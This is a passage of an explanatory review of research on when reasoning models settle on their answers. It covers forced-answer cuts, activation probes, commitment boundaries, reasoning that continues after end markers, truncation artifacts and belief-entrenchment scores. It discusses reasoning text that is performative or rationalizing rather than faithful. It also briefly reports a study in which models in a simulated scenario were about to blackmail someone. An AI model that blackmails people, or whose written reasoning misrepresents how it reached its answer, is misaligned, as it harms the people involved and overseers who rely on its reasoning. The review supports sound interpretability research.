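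Smoothing can also hide a real change. With k = 3, an answer that first appears at one of the last two cuts never qualifies, so the smoothed sequence doesn't end on the model's final answer. This is most likely in short traces, and is easy to catch by comparing the last smoothed answer with the model's final one.

These choices can change the result as much as using a different model would. On problems from the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition, Datta and colleagues measured the share of reasoning after the last switch as 16.4% without smoothing and 32.9% with it. A reported share of late reasoning therefore means little unless the reader also knows the spacing of the cuts and the smoothing rule.

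### A run of matching answers is not a settling point

The settling point is known only in hindsight, so *Settle* (2026), which trains models to stop earlier, takes its training labels from finished traces. While the model is still writing, an observer can see only that the last few forced answers agree.

Getting the same answer several times in a row is weak evidence that a model's answer has stopped changing. *CALM* (2026) followed a 7-billion-parameter model through olympiad problems until two consecutive trial answers matched. Those answers were right 46.0% of the time, compared with 56.4% for the answers at the end of the full traces. In the VERS experiment, even boxed answers that had appeared four times in a row were right only 39.5% of the time, and letting the model continue raised accuracy to about 53%.

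### How often answers change depends on the task

Datta and colleagues ran the procedure on five models, one of them at two levels of reasoning effort, and on four kinds of task. They report that Qwen3-4B, the smallest model, changed its answer on only 32% of queries and wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. Both figures combine very different tasks. The table gives the smoothed results for this model.

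| Task | Traces | Answer changed at least once | Changes per trace | Tokens after the last change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a software tool | 1,000 | 1.2% | 0.02 | 856 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 1,000 | 33.0% | 0.61 | 867 |
| Writing a search query | 1,000 | 37.0% | 0.41 | 107 |
| Numeric mathematics problems | 500 | 76.5% | 1.64 | 1,193 |

Weighting the tasks by their number of traces gives 31%, close to the headline 32%. A different mix of tasks could give almost anything from 1% to 77%, so we can't infer much from the 32% about any particular use of the model.

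Another problem with the 760-token figure is that it is close to the plain average of the last column, which seems to cover only traces in which the answer changed. For tool selection, the paper puts the late share at 57%, even though the answer never changed in 98.8% of traces, which therefore consist entirely of late reasoning. Including them would bring the share close to 100%. The tool-selection figure of 856 tokens therefore appears to rest on about 12 traces, yet it has a quarter of the weight in the average. For multiple-choice questions, including the unchanged traces would raise the late share from 43% to roughly 70%, based on the trace lengths in the paper's early-stopping tests.

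A model's answer can settle early even when the problem is hard for it. Datta and colleagues also tested Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, where accuracy was only 5.2% but the answer never changed in 49% of traces. On the AIME problems, accuracy was 73% and the answer never changed in 27% of traces. A model may keep its first guess when it can't make progress on a problem.

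### The commitment boundary

The settling point depends only on which answer the model gives, and ignores how confident the model is in it. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tracked confidence instead. They forced an answer after every sentence and recorded the probability pᵢ that the model gave it. They call the sentence with the largest rise the commitment boundary:

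i* = argmaxᵢ (pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁)

The paper defines pᵢ in two different ways. The main text uses the probability of whichever answer the model favours at that point, while an appendix uses the probability of the final answer's first token. Under the main text's definition, the largest rise in pᵢ could be for a wrong answer that the model later drops.

Confidence tended to rise suddenly. When the model gpt-oss-20b worked on 500 competition-style math problems, its confidence was mostly close to either its starting level or its final level. The largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary's position varied between models. Across four benchmarks, Google's Gemma 4 26B reached it after 13–23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%.

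The boundary and the settling point can be far apart. Suppose a model would answer D from the start with a probability of 0.40, and a sentence halfway through raises that to 0.95. The forced answer never changes, so the settling point is at the beginning, while the boundary is in the middle. A brief flip to another answer near the end can move the settling point to the end without moving the boundary. The settling point is needed to determine when stopping would have preserved the answer, while the boundary is more useful for finding the sentence that raised the answer's probability.

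The two kinds of study also use different traces. Scalena and colleagues left out traces in which the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, or in which reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. Many of those traces would have settled immediately. Scalena and colleagues' finding that the boundary falls around the middle of the trace, on average, therefore applies to questions where reasoning made a clear difference, and isn't comparable with Lorup's finding that half of all traces settled within the first 36% of their length.

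### Corrupting the numbers before and after the boundary

Cutting a trace at the boundary shows that the model can reach its answer without the later text, but that text may still affect the answer when it is present. Scalena and colleagues tested this by changing numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on the 2025 AIME problems, adding or subtracting between 1 and 5 at random. They either kept the whole trace and corrupted the text after the boundary, or cut the trace at the boundary and corrupted the remaining text.

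| Share of numbers changed | Answer survived, later text corrupted | Answer survived, earlier text corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95% | 61% |
| 50% | 72% | 27% |

The earlier text clearly mattered more, although the design exaggerates the difference. When the researchers corrupted the later text, the model could still read an intact derivation above it, but when they corrupted the earlier text, they also removed everything after it, leaving the model no intact derivation to use.

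Scalena and colleagues call the later text epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the answer without influencing it. Their result doesn't support a strong version of that claim. When half of the later numbers were changed, the answer changed in 28% of runs, so the model was still using that text. It may only have been copying. AIME answers are whole numbers, so the test can change the answer itself wherever the model restates it, which it may do several times near the end. If the model then copies the most recent restatement, its final answer changes even though the later reasoning didn't affect it. Repeating the test with the restated answers left intact would distinguish copying from use of the reasoning. Scalena and colleagues also caution that the later text may have uses their test can't detect, such as supporting follow-up questions.

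### Reading the answer from activations

Forcing an answer after every sentence is slow, and the interruption can affect the result. A probe doesn't need to interrupt the model because it reads the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes each token. Each layer of the network produces a long list of these numbers, called a vector, for every token.

The simplest version, a linear probe, works from one token's vector. For each answer option, it multiplies the numbers in the vector by a set of learned weights and adds up the results. It then predicts the option with the highest total. To train it, researchers take activations from partway through finished traces and adjust the weights until the probe predicts the answer the model eventually gave.

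Linear probes do badly on long reasoning. Boppana and colleagues report that the best probe for DeepSeek-R1 predicted the model's answer to four-option questions only 32% of the time. *Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought*, a post on an online forum, reports that probes for Gemma-3-27B, tested on 500 two-option questions, stayed near chance until about the last 40 tokens of traces that averaged 260. The post concludes that the model mostly works out its answer at the very end.

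Another explanation is that no single token carries the answer. An attention probe can combine information from all the tokens so far. It gives each token a score, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes a weighted average of the vectors:

wⱼ = exp(q · hⱼ) / Σₘ exp(q · hₘ)  and  c = Σⱼ wⱼhⱼ

Here hⱼ is the vector for token j, and q is a vector learned in training that gives high scores to informative tokens. The probe predicts the answer from the average, c. If the model wrote "so it must be B" 300 tokens ago and has since written about something else, the probe can give most of the weight to the earlier sentence. Boppana and colleagues trained their attention probes on prefixes of random length so they would work anywhere in a trace.

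With the same data and layer, the attention probe was right 88% of the time. This suggests that the failure with Gemma may be due more to the probes than to the model, and the post proposes attention probes as a next step. The comparison isn't exact, since the post used a different model and trained its probes to predict the correct answer, whether or not the model gave it.

Boppana and colleagues also trained an attention probe on random labels, and it did no better than chance. This is evidence that the probe trained on the real labels had not just memorised its training examples. But a probe can predict an answer before the model has settled on it, and theirs beat chance while DeepSeek-R1 was still reading the question. A reading of 60% for option B is best understood as a forecast, and the model may still change its answer.

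### Comparing the model's answer with what its text reveals

Boppana and colleagues used three methods to predict a model's final answer from part of its reasoning: an attention probe, a forced answer, and an outside reader. The reader was another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which saw only the question and the text so far. It had to name the option the first model seemed to favour, or reply "N/A" if the text gave no clear sign. When the probe and the forced answer predict the final answer well before the reader does, the first model could already give an answer that isn't yet clear from its text.

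They tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science problems that usually take several steps. On MMLU, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from the start, and the reader reached similar accuracy later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started out much less accurate and improved gradually.

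The researchers scored the difference between how steeply the reader's and the probe's accuracy rose, with 0 meaning that they rose at the same rate. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on the harder GPQA-Diamond. GPT-OSS-120B's score fell only by about half, from 0.435 to 0.227.

Part of the gap on easy questions comes from the test itself. The reader had instructions not to solve the question and to choose "N/A" when in doubt, so it had little chance of being right at the beginning of a trace. The model, when forced to answer, could use everything it had learned. A model that knows the capital of France will produce a gap on that question even if its first sentence states the answer, because the reader has no evidence of the answer before that sentence. A gap that lasts for hundreds of tokens is more informative than one at the start.

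Boppana and colleagues also tested four smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The probe's accuracy on MMLU, averaged over all positions in the trace, rose from 55% for the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters) to 73% for the largest (32 billion). It was 88% for DeepSeek-R1 itself, which has 671 billion. Larger models probably know more of the answers before they start. The smaller models also had different base models and training, so size may not be the only cause.

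### Backtracking and hesitation

If models wrote "wait, that's wrong" while their internal answer was stable, that would suggest the hesitation is only a habit of style. To test this, Boppana and colleagues picked out the traces in which the probe gave one option at least 90% from start to finish, which were 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 MMLU traces. They counted how often the model backtracked, reconsidered or reported a sudden realisation.

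These moments occurred about 2 times per 100 steps in the confident traces and 4.5 times in the others. For GPT-OSS-120B, the rates were 5.3 and 9.6. The paper's abstract says that such moments appear "almost exclusively" where the probe shows large shifts, but the rate is only about half as high in the confident traces, which supports the much weaker claim that hesitation is an unreliable sign of real uncertainty.

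Written hesitation is even less reliable as a guide to when the answer changed. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were twice as common in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe's reading as elsewhere. The pattern didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, the hesitation tended to come before the shift, and the results varied a good deal with window size. Scalena and colleagues also found that sentences starting with words like "wait" and "but" were about equally common before and after the commitment boundary, so searching a trace for these words won't locate the point where the answer settled.

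### Step-by-step agreement between activations and text

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* compares activations with text at every step, across nine models and seven benchmarks. It uses the logit lens, which passes activations from a layer inside the network through the model's output stage to see which token they already make most likely. It counts the model as committed when the correct answer's token has a probability above 0.3, and counts the text as having reached the answer once the correct answer appears anywhere in it.

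The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps. The study sorted the disagreements into overlapping types, and 58.0% of its 168,302 detections were steps where the internal reading hardly changed. It interprets these steps as text written after the model had committed to an answer.

Both measures track the correct answer, which isn't always the model's answer. If a model is committed to a wrong option and never mentions the right one, both measures register no commitment and the step counts as agreement. In a multiple-choice question, the text can also count as reaching the answer just by listing the options. So the 61.9% figure shows that the two measures often diverge, but it is only a rough guide to how often a model's text lags behind its own answer.

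### Task difficulty or model family

These studies disagree about what makes an answer settle early. Boppana and colleagues emphasise difficulty, because easy recall questions produced early answers and hard science questions produced late ones. Scalena and colleagues conclude that model family matters more. In their data, the commitment boundary varied across benchmarks by 10 percentage points for Gemma and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, but a gap of 20 points still separated the two models' ranges.

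The step-level study found large differences between benchmarks but no significant difference between its four main models. Its test treated variation between benchmarks as noise, which made differences between models harder to detect. Accounting for that variation roughly doubles the test statistic, from 0.91 to about 1.9, which is still not significant with so few models. The averages also hide a split on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, where four models had agreement scores of about 0.90 and the other five scored between 0.13 and 0.25. The Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters were in the high group, but the 14-billion one was in the low group. Neither size nor family explains this, so the measure may not work properly with some models' answer formats.

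One reason for the disagreement is that difficulty depends on the model. Lanham and colleagues gave models of several sizes addition problems with between 2 and 16 numbers. Reasoning changed the answer less often for easier sums and for larger models. A large model may be able to do a sum immediately that a small model has to work through, so some of the apparent difference between models comes from how hard the question is for each of them.

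*Thinking Past the Answer* defines a problem's difficulty for a given model as the length of the shortest reasoning prefix from which the model answers correctly. This definition is useful for comparing models, but using it to explain early settling would be circular, because if a model finds the right answer and keeps it, the shortest such prefix ends at the settling point. Accuracy without any reasoning would be a more independent measure of difficulty.

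*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) offers more evidence that relative difficulty matters. Models given corrupted reasoning tended to ignore it on easy tasks and follow it to a wrong answer on hard ones. Difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the variation that the paper's statistical analysis could explain, and the type of corruption accounted for 0.8%. That comparison doesn't show that difficulty matters more than model family. Extra training in reasoning partly offset the effect of difficulty in one model.

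Scalena and colleagues also left out questions the model could answer without reasoning. This removed many of the easy questions, where Boppana and colleagues found the strongest effect, so difficulty was bound to look less important in the remaining traces.

Scalena and colleagues also measure the boundary as a fraction of the trace, and that fraction depends on how much the model writes afterwards. If two models reach the boundary after 600 tokens, but one stops at 900 and the other at 3,000, the boundary falls 67% of the way through the first trace and 20% of the way through the second.

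Datta and colleagues' results help separate these effects. Whether the answer changed depended mostly on the task. After smoothing, it changed in 62–87% of numeric traces and in no more than 4% of tool-selection traces, whichever model they used. The late share, which is how much the model wrote after the last change, varied far more between models, ranging from 28% to 70% on numeric problems where the answer changed.

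Even a single model can vary that much. When Datta and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort from medium to high, the text after the last change on numeric problems grew from 467 to 1,437 tokens, and the late share rose from 28% to 52%. Training can also change how much text follows the settling point. When Lorup trained Qwen3.5-9B on its own shortest correct traces, 86% of the reasoning tokens saved were from after that point.

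Whether reasoning changes the answer therefore seems to depend more on the task, while how long the reasoning continues after the answer settles seems to depend more on the model and its settings. To test this more firmly, researchers could match questions by how often each model gets them right without reasoning, then report token counts separately for before and after the answer settles.

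## Check that the measurement has not created the result

Forcing an answer partway through a trace interferes with the model, so some of what researchers observe may be its response to the interference. The choice of traces and the limit on their length can also produce a result.

### A forced answer shows what is available

Suppose a model reads "What is 17 + 25?", writes "The user wants a sum", and is then made to answer at once. If it answers 42, that doesn't mean it had already decided on 42. Producing the forced answer takes further computation, and a model that can add two small numbers without writing out the steps can do so at that point. The test shows that the model could produce 42 from that prefix. It may not have computed 42 until it was made to answer, and it might have settled on a different answer if it had kept reasoning.

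*Drop the Act* (2026) calls every step performative once the model would answer correctly if forced to. It describes this as testing temporal faithfulness, meaning whether the model keeps writing after its answer is recoverable. Whether the written steps support the answer and whether they caused it are separate questions. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) says that asking for "only the answer" may change how the model processes the question. Scalena and colleagues call their forcing words "a soft intervention" because the words push the model to commit to an answer when it might have kept reasoning.

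A good control is to let the model continue reasoning from the same prefix many times and record its final answers. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) does this with 100 continuations per sentence. Suppose the forced answer at some prefix is D, but only 60 of 100 continuations end in D. D was the model's best guess at that point, but further reasoning would have replaced it 40% of the time. In a single trace that happened to end in D, the settling point could still fall at or before that prefix.

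The way researchers draw the forced answers can also create or hide a change. If a model would answer D with probability 0.9 at each of 20 cuts, and each forced answer is a random draw, all 20 will match only 12% of the time. The other 88% of traces will seem to contain a change of answer, although the probability stayed the same. Always taking the most probable answer would hide a real change, such as a rise in the probability of D from 0.51 to 0.99. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods* (2026) avoids both problems by drawing 16 answers at every cut, from no reasoning to the complete trace, and recording the share that are correct.

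Forcing an answer after the complete trace is a useful check by itself. No reasoning is missing, so any difference from the model's natural answer comes from the forcing. That difference can be large. In *Settle*, the same base model scored 77.95% with its natural endings and 86.11% with forced answers. *Settle* also compared a model trained to stop earlier with a simpler baseline that only adjusts the token that closes the reasoning. Which of the two scored higher depended on the scoring method, although the gap was less than a percentage point either way.

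Studies also use the word "commitment" for different things. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* compared how often a model had committed to an answer by the middle of its trace with how closely its text matched the timing of its internal commitment. Across 56 combinations of model and benchmark, the two measures were almost uncorrelated (0.048). A model that commits early may also write its answer early, so early commitment doesn't necessarily mean that the text lags behind.

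### The model may keep reasoning after the marker

Inserting the end-of-reasoning marker doesn't always stop a model from reasoning. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, found that models sometimes carried on reasoning in the answer section and then wrote a second end marker. Researchers who recorded only the final answer would then credit the prefix with reasoning the model did afterwards.

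They tested two early-exit methods. DEER stops the reasoning when confidence in a trial answer is high enough, and DynaSoR stops it when successive trial answers agree. The table gives the share of runs with a second marker, averaged over five benchmarks.

| Model | DEER | DynaSoR |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 16.3% | 28.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 33.9% | 22.8% |

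When R1-Distill-14B ended its reasoning by itself on a set of mathematics problems, no second marker appeared. When early exit removed more than 90% of the trace, a second marker appeared about 40% of the time. This is a particular problem for research on settling, because the evidence that a model had its answer from the start comes from the earliest cuts.

The extra text looks like the reasoning that the cut removed. Its length correlated with the number of tokens saved (0.67), and almost all uses of "wait" came before the second marker. Reasoning may also sometimes continue without a second marker, so these rates could be underestimates.

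Koh and colleagues trace part of the problem to attention, the mechanism that determines how much each new token draws on earlier ones. They suspected that later tokens gave the inserted marker too little weight, so they raised the marker's attention score by a constant. For R1-Distill-14B with DEER, the share of runs with a second marker fell from 16.3% to 3.8%, and the average answer length fell from 1,252 tokens to 667. Raising the score of the token just before the marker instead made the problem worse.

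Attention explains less of the behaviour in QwQ-32B, where the same method only reduced the rate from 33.9% to 28.0%. The model wrote a second marker in 60.3% of runs even when it skipped the reasoning phase, which suggests it learned this habit in training.

Some of R1-Distill-14B's correct answers depended on text it wrote after the supposed stopping point. On the 99 mathematics problems where it had resumed reasoning, strengthening the marker lowered its accuracy from 91.9% to 79.8%.

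Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) report the same behaviour in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* and call it "reasoning leakage". When they cut reasoning off early on hard problems, the answers were sometimes ten times as long as usual. Counting the tokens in each forced answer reveals the problem, and a fixed answer format usually limits it. When Koh and colleagues opened the answer box immediately after the marker, R1-Distill-14B's answers averaged 136 tokens. But Wu and colleagues found that a fixed format made little difference on programming tasks, because the models often reasoned in code comments.

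Simply forbidding a second marker doesn't work. The ban guaranteed a measured rate of zero, but answers grew to 2,189 tokens and accuracy fell from 73.3% to 69.4%.

### Broken-off reasoning can do worse than none

In *Broken Chains*, Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) capped four commercial models at 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the tokens they would normally use on competition mathematics, and compared truncated reasoning with answering directly.

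- **DeepSeek-V3.2** scored 17% with truncated reasoning and 53% with none at the 50% cap. At the 30% cap, the scores were 7% and 47%.
- **Gemini 3 Flash** scored 17% with truncated reasoning and 67% with none at the 10% cap.
- **GPT-5.1** got nothing right with truncated reasoning at the 10% cap, and did better with none.
- **Grok 4.1** scored 83% with truncated reasoning at the 10% cap, better than with none, and 97% at the 70% cap.

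The percentages fit a set of 30 problems. If that is the number, DeepSeek's 53% and 17% would be 16 and 5 right answers, which is a big difference even for a small test.

Su and colleagues conclude that incomplete reasoning actively misleads models, but missing answers could explain much of the pattern they found. The paper describes a token limit but doesn't mention any step that makes the model answer when it reaches that limit. A model that runs out of tokens mid-sentence may give no answer and score zero, however good its reasoning was. The limits also differed between conditions, because each was a percentage of the tokens the model normally used in that condition.

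Partial reasoning looks more useful in experiments where the model does give an answer. Wu and colleagues ended the reasoning at five points and found that accuracy mostly rose with later cuts. In Koh and colleagues' tests, R1-Distill-14B averaged 57.7% with no reasoning, 73.3% with DEER and 76.9% with its full trace. These results make harm from truncation look less general than *Broken Chains* suggests, but they don't cleanly refute it, because DEER's exit points weren't arbitrary and the model sometimes resumed reasoning.

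Researchers can separate the two explanations by forcing an answer at every cap and reporting missing answers separately from wrong ones. The distinction also matters for measuring settling points, because a model disrupted by the cut may give a wrong answer from a prefix that would have led it to the right one. The answer will then seem to settle later than it did.

### Changing a step can change how the model works

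Another common test is to alter a step in the trace and check whether the model's next step or answer follows from the altered step. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) found that the alteration can itself change what the model relies on.

Researchers asked GPT-OSS-20B to add pairs of three-digit numbers, which it might be able to do without written working. They wrote 256 traces in a fixed format. For 111 + 435, the trace adds 400 to reach 511, then 30 to reach 541, then 5 to reach 546. If they change 511 to 611 at the start of the second addition, a model that uses that number should write 641 next. Across the five steps they tested, the model followed the altered number 39.3% of the time on average.

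A further test suggests that the written steps matter more than that figure might imply. The number 511 appears twice, as the result of the first addition and the start of the second. Changing only the first copy redirected the model in 9.4% of cases, changing only the second did so in 21.1%, and changing both did so every time. The model evidently used the written number when the copies agreed, and usually relied on another source, perhaps the original question, when they didn't.

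The researchers also let the model continue freely after an altered step. Two people labelled 60 continuations, and a language model labelled all 3,072.

| What the model did next | People's labels | Language model's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correction: acknowledged the error and fixed it | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Follow-through: carried the error to a wrong answer | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| Recovery: added an unnecessary step that led back to the right answer | 10.0% | 15.7% |
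| Override: reasoned with the error, then gave the right answer anyway | 13.3% | 6.0% |

The 60 continuations came from only five sums, which may account for some of the disagreement. Recovery and override suggest the model was working towards an answer it already had. Correction and follow-through suggest it was using its written steps, although Kang and colleagues note that a correction could also come from an answer the model already knew.

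This complicates a test that Lanham and colleagues used, in which the experimenter inserts a mistake into the model's reasoning and checks whether the final answer changes. An unchanged answer is supposed to indicate that the reasoning didn't matter, but a model that uses its reasoning will also keep its answer if it corrects the mistake.

#### Where the repair happens

A model may also compensate without writing anything. To find out where in the network this happens, Kang and colleagues replaced the activations for the altered number one layer at a time, concentrating on the second addition. The model mostly followed the altered number when they intervened in layers 5–19, and mostly kept the original result when they intervened earlier or later. They attribute this to the early layers detecting the inconsistency, so that a change made after them goes undetected. A change made too late no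 longer affects the output.

They then tested whether the model was shifting its attention away from the altered number. They recorded attention patterns on 20 other sums and imposed them on the model as it read the altered traces. The model followed the altered number 73.3% of the time with patterns from unaltered sums and 14.7% of the time with patterns from altered sums, which is close to the 21.1% with no patterns imposed. The ordinary test therefore seems to have greatly understated how much this step mattered in an undisturbed trace.

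In the second addition, the clearest case, both kinds of imposed attention pattern made the model follow the alteration less often than usual when it first stated the sum, so imposing a pattern can itself do damage. The amount of repair also depends on the model, as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B followed altered numbers considerably more often than GPT-OSS-20B did.

#### More natural edits

Inserted text may have less effect on a model's reasoning if the model would not have written it itself. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubts or ethical concerns into the reasoning of models that were about to blackmail someone in a simulated scenario. Sentences written by hand or taken from other traces had no effect on the text around them in about 25–28% of cases, compared with 11.4% for sentences sampled from the same model at the same point. Sampled sentences also had larger effects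 on whether the model went through with the blackmail, although they changed its immediate plan only slightly more often (67%, compared with 62–65%).

Deleting a sentence raises a similar problem because the model may make the same point later. Macar and colleagues therefore resample until the point does not reappear in the trace, and then measure the effect of removing it.

### The sample can decide the result

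Scalena and colleagues leave out questions that the model answers correctly without reasoning, which can change the late share a good deal. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly from the start and settles halfway through its trace on the other 50. The average late share is 75% over all 100 questions, but 50% after the exclusion. Datta and colleagues keep such questions, and on their multiple-choice set Qwen3-4B's answer never changed in 59% of traces, even before smoothing. Both choices are defensible, but the resulting averages describe different sets of questions.

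Scalena and colleagues also exclude a trace if an earlier, different answer begins with the same token as the final one, because their confidence measure might not distinguish the two. Traces that go through more answers are more likely to contain such an overlap. Traces with confident intermediate guesses averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for those without, so this filter probably removes long traces with many changes more often than short ones.

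Keeping only finished traces can also bias a comparison. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) compares three training stages of one model on addition, keeping only the problems the model finished both with and without written reasoning. That left 383 problems for the first stage, 312 for the second and 291 for the last. Each stage's gain from reasoning is a fair comparison on its own problems, but comparing gains between stages is less reliable because the problems differ. Using only problems that all three stages finished would remove that difference.

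Long traces are not representative of all traces. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) reports that unusually long traces tended to end in failure for DeepSeek-R1 and a model distilled from it, but not for QwQ or Qwen3. A study of long traces would therefore overrepresent failures for some models but not others.

Even without exclusions, long traces can dominate an average over tokens. Suppose nine traces have 1,000 tokens each, 20% of them late, and the tenth has 11,000 tokens, 80% of them late. Late reasoning makes up 53% of all tokens, but the average late share per trace is 26%. The 53% figure is the right one for estimating cost, while the 26% figure better describes a typical trace.

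A mix of tasks can also create a trend along the trace that looks like growing commitment to an answer. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, errors carried through to the answer in 33.5% of cases when inserted early and 22.5% when inserted late. But among cases with three or four steps left, the rates were 29.4% and 30.6%. Difficult reasoning tasks raised the late figure, so the paper concludes that difficulty mattered more than position.

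### A token cap can pass for a finding

*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) describes how a token limit nearly reversed a conclusion. The study asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away, and measured how often it wrongly recommended walking. With reasoning on and a limit of 1,024 tokens, the model did so in 45–95% of runs, depending on the system prompt. The rates with reasoning off were 85–100%, so reasoning seemed to help.

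Jo then read the 35 reasoning runs that had given no answer and found that the token cap had cut off 31 of them before they finished reasoning. The score counted wrong answers as a share of all runs, so a run with no answer counted the same as a correct one. With a cap of 4,096 tokens, no run was cut off, and the error rate with reasoning was also 85–100%.

Truncation is harder to spot when it affects every condition to a different degree. In a pilot for *Retrieved but not ranked* (2026), a study of retrieval systems, the cap truncated 49.6% of answers overall. It truncated 50–53% when the model received additional context and 38.6% when it didn't, so the researchers discarded the pilot. In one condition, accuracy was 63.6% over all answers and 82.9% over complete ones. The higher figure may overstate accuracy because the questions a model finishes within the cap may be easier.

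The same project used a language model to judge 2,000 items, and the cap truncated 63.3% of its responses. The software still extracted a verdict from them, so extracting a verdict does not prove that the model had finished.

When a rerun is too expensive, the answers you have still limit what the error rate can be. If 9 of 20 runs give the wrong answer, 3 give the right one and 8 give none, the true error rate for those runs is between 45%, if all the missing answers would have been right, and 85%, if all would have been wrong. A comparison that depends on where the rate falls in that range is inconclusive.

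### Controls to look for

Most of these controls require inserting text into a trace or restarting the model from a prefix, which many commercial providers don't allow. The evidence therefore comes mainly from models with downloadable weights.

| Control | What it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Force an answer after the complete trace and compare it with the natural one | The forcing words changed the answer |
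| Draw several forced answers at each cut | Random variation looked like a change of answer |
| Let the model continue from the same prefix many times | An available answer passed for a settled one |
| Fix the answer format and count the tokens in each forced answer | Reasoning after the marker produced the answer |
| Force an answer at every cap, and include a run with no reasoning | Missing answers looked like harm from partial reasoning |
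| Alter every copy of a number, and use replacements the model might have written | The model's repair of an edit made a step look unimportant |
| Report results with and without exclusions, on the same questions for every model | The choice of traces produced the difference |
| Record how each run ended, and repeat truncated runs with a higher cap | The token limit produced the difference |

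## Test whether late reasoning is checking or rationalization

An answer that never changes can follow either careful checking or rationalization. In the two-check example, the model still gives A on 900 of 1,000 questions after checking. It keeps A on 96% of the questions where A is right and on only 36% of those where it is wrong. A model whose checks had no influence could also give A on 900 questions, but it would keep A equally often in both groups.

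A confirmation rate means little unless it is reported separately for right and wrong provisional answers. *First Try Matters* (2025) reports that over 90% of reflections in the traces of eight models confirmed the earlier answer, and that usually fewer than 2% replaced a wrong answer with a right one. Even a perfect checker would score under 2% if 95% of first answers were right and each trace contained three reflections, because 100 traces would then contain 300 reflections but only five wrong answers to correct. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, which is more worrying.

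*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) makes this kind of split. When the first step of the reasoning was wrong, the final answer was usually wrong too. When the first step was already enough to produce the right answer, the model wrote about as much afterwards as it did after a wrong one. The similar lengths suggest that the model keeps writing out of habit more than in response to doubt. It is harder to interpret why wrong answers persist, because first steps go wrong more often on hard questions, where a model that really is checking its work may still be unable to find its mistake. A small difference between the two rates therefore doesn't show rationalization, though a large one does show that checking works.

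### The expected-evidence test

A more revealing test looks at confidence. Before a check, a reasoner with consistent beliefs can't expect the result to make it more confident, on average, that a particular answer is right. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, derives this from basic probability. If H is a claim and E is a possible piece of evidence, then

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

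The right-hand side is the average of the later beliefs, weighted by how likely each one is. A wiki page of the same name equates the rule with the law of total expectation.

In the two-check example, the first check is favourable 74% of the time, and when it is, it raises the probability of A from 0.9 to 0.973. The other 26% of the time, it lowers the probability to 0.692. The average probability after the check is 0.74 × 0.973 + 0.26 × 0.692 = 0.9, the same as before.

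Yudkowsky illustrates a violation with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and wrote about their trials in 1631. In these trials, a bad life counted as proof of guilt, and so did a good one, because witches were said to pretend to be virtuous. Anyone who followed a single trial heard only one of these arguments, and it might have sounded reasonable. Spee could see the problem because he knew of many cases. A single reasoning trace may also look reasonable on its own, so the test needs many traces.

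A model that accepts favourable checks and explains away adverse ones would fail this test. A favourable check would raise its confidence in A from 90% to 97.3%, but an adverse one would leave it at 90%. Its confidence after one check would average 95.4%, although A is right on only 90% of the questions. More checks widen this gap. When A is wrong, two checks in ten are favourable on average, and a model that counts only those two will be 99.3% confident in A.

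The test has to follow one fixed answer, because confidence in whichever answer is currently ahead should rise as a benefit of checking. Under the two-check plan, that confidence and accuracy both rise from 0.900 to 0.928.

Confidence in a fixed answer can also rise because the model was underconfident at the start, so the experimenter needs to know how often the first answers were right. If average confidence in them rises from 80% to 95% and 95% of them are right, the reasoning has corrected an underestimate. If only 80% are right, the reasoning has made the model overconfident.

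Passing the test is only weak evidence of checking, because the test can detect one-sided updating but not a failure to update. A model that repeats its argument five times and stays at exactly 0.9 passes, and so does one that ignores every result.

### Belief entrenchment in language models

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, applied this test to six language models. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value, as a consistent reasoner's confidence should. The researchers had a separate model, usually GPT-4o, read each step of the reasoning and score from 0 to 1 how strongly it favoured a claim. They then fitted a straight line:

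change in belief = M × earlier belief + constant

The slope M is the Martingale Score. If M is zero, the earlier belief doesn't help predict the change. If M is 0.1, a belief of 0.8 gains 0.06 more in the next step, on average, than a belief of 0.2. High beliefs then tend to rise relative to low ones, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment.

The study used forecasting questions, opinions from a web forum where people ask others to change their minds, and decisions on whether a conference should accept a paper. The score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and prompt. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for conference decisions and 0.103 for opinions. All three exceptions came from conference decisions with a prompt instructing the model to stick to its initial view, which is odd because this prompt should have produced the highest scores.

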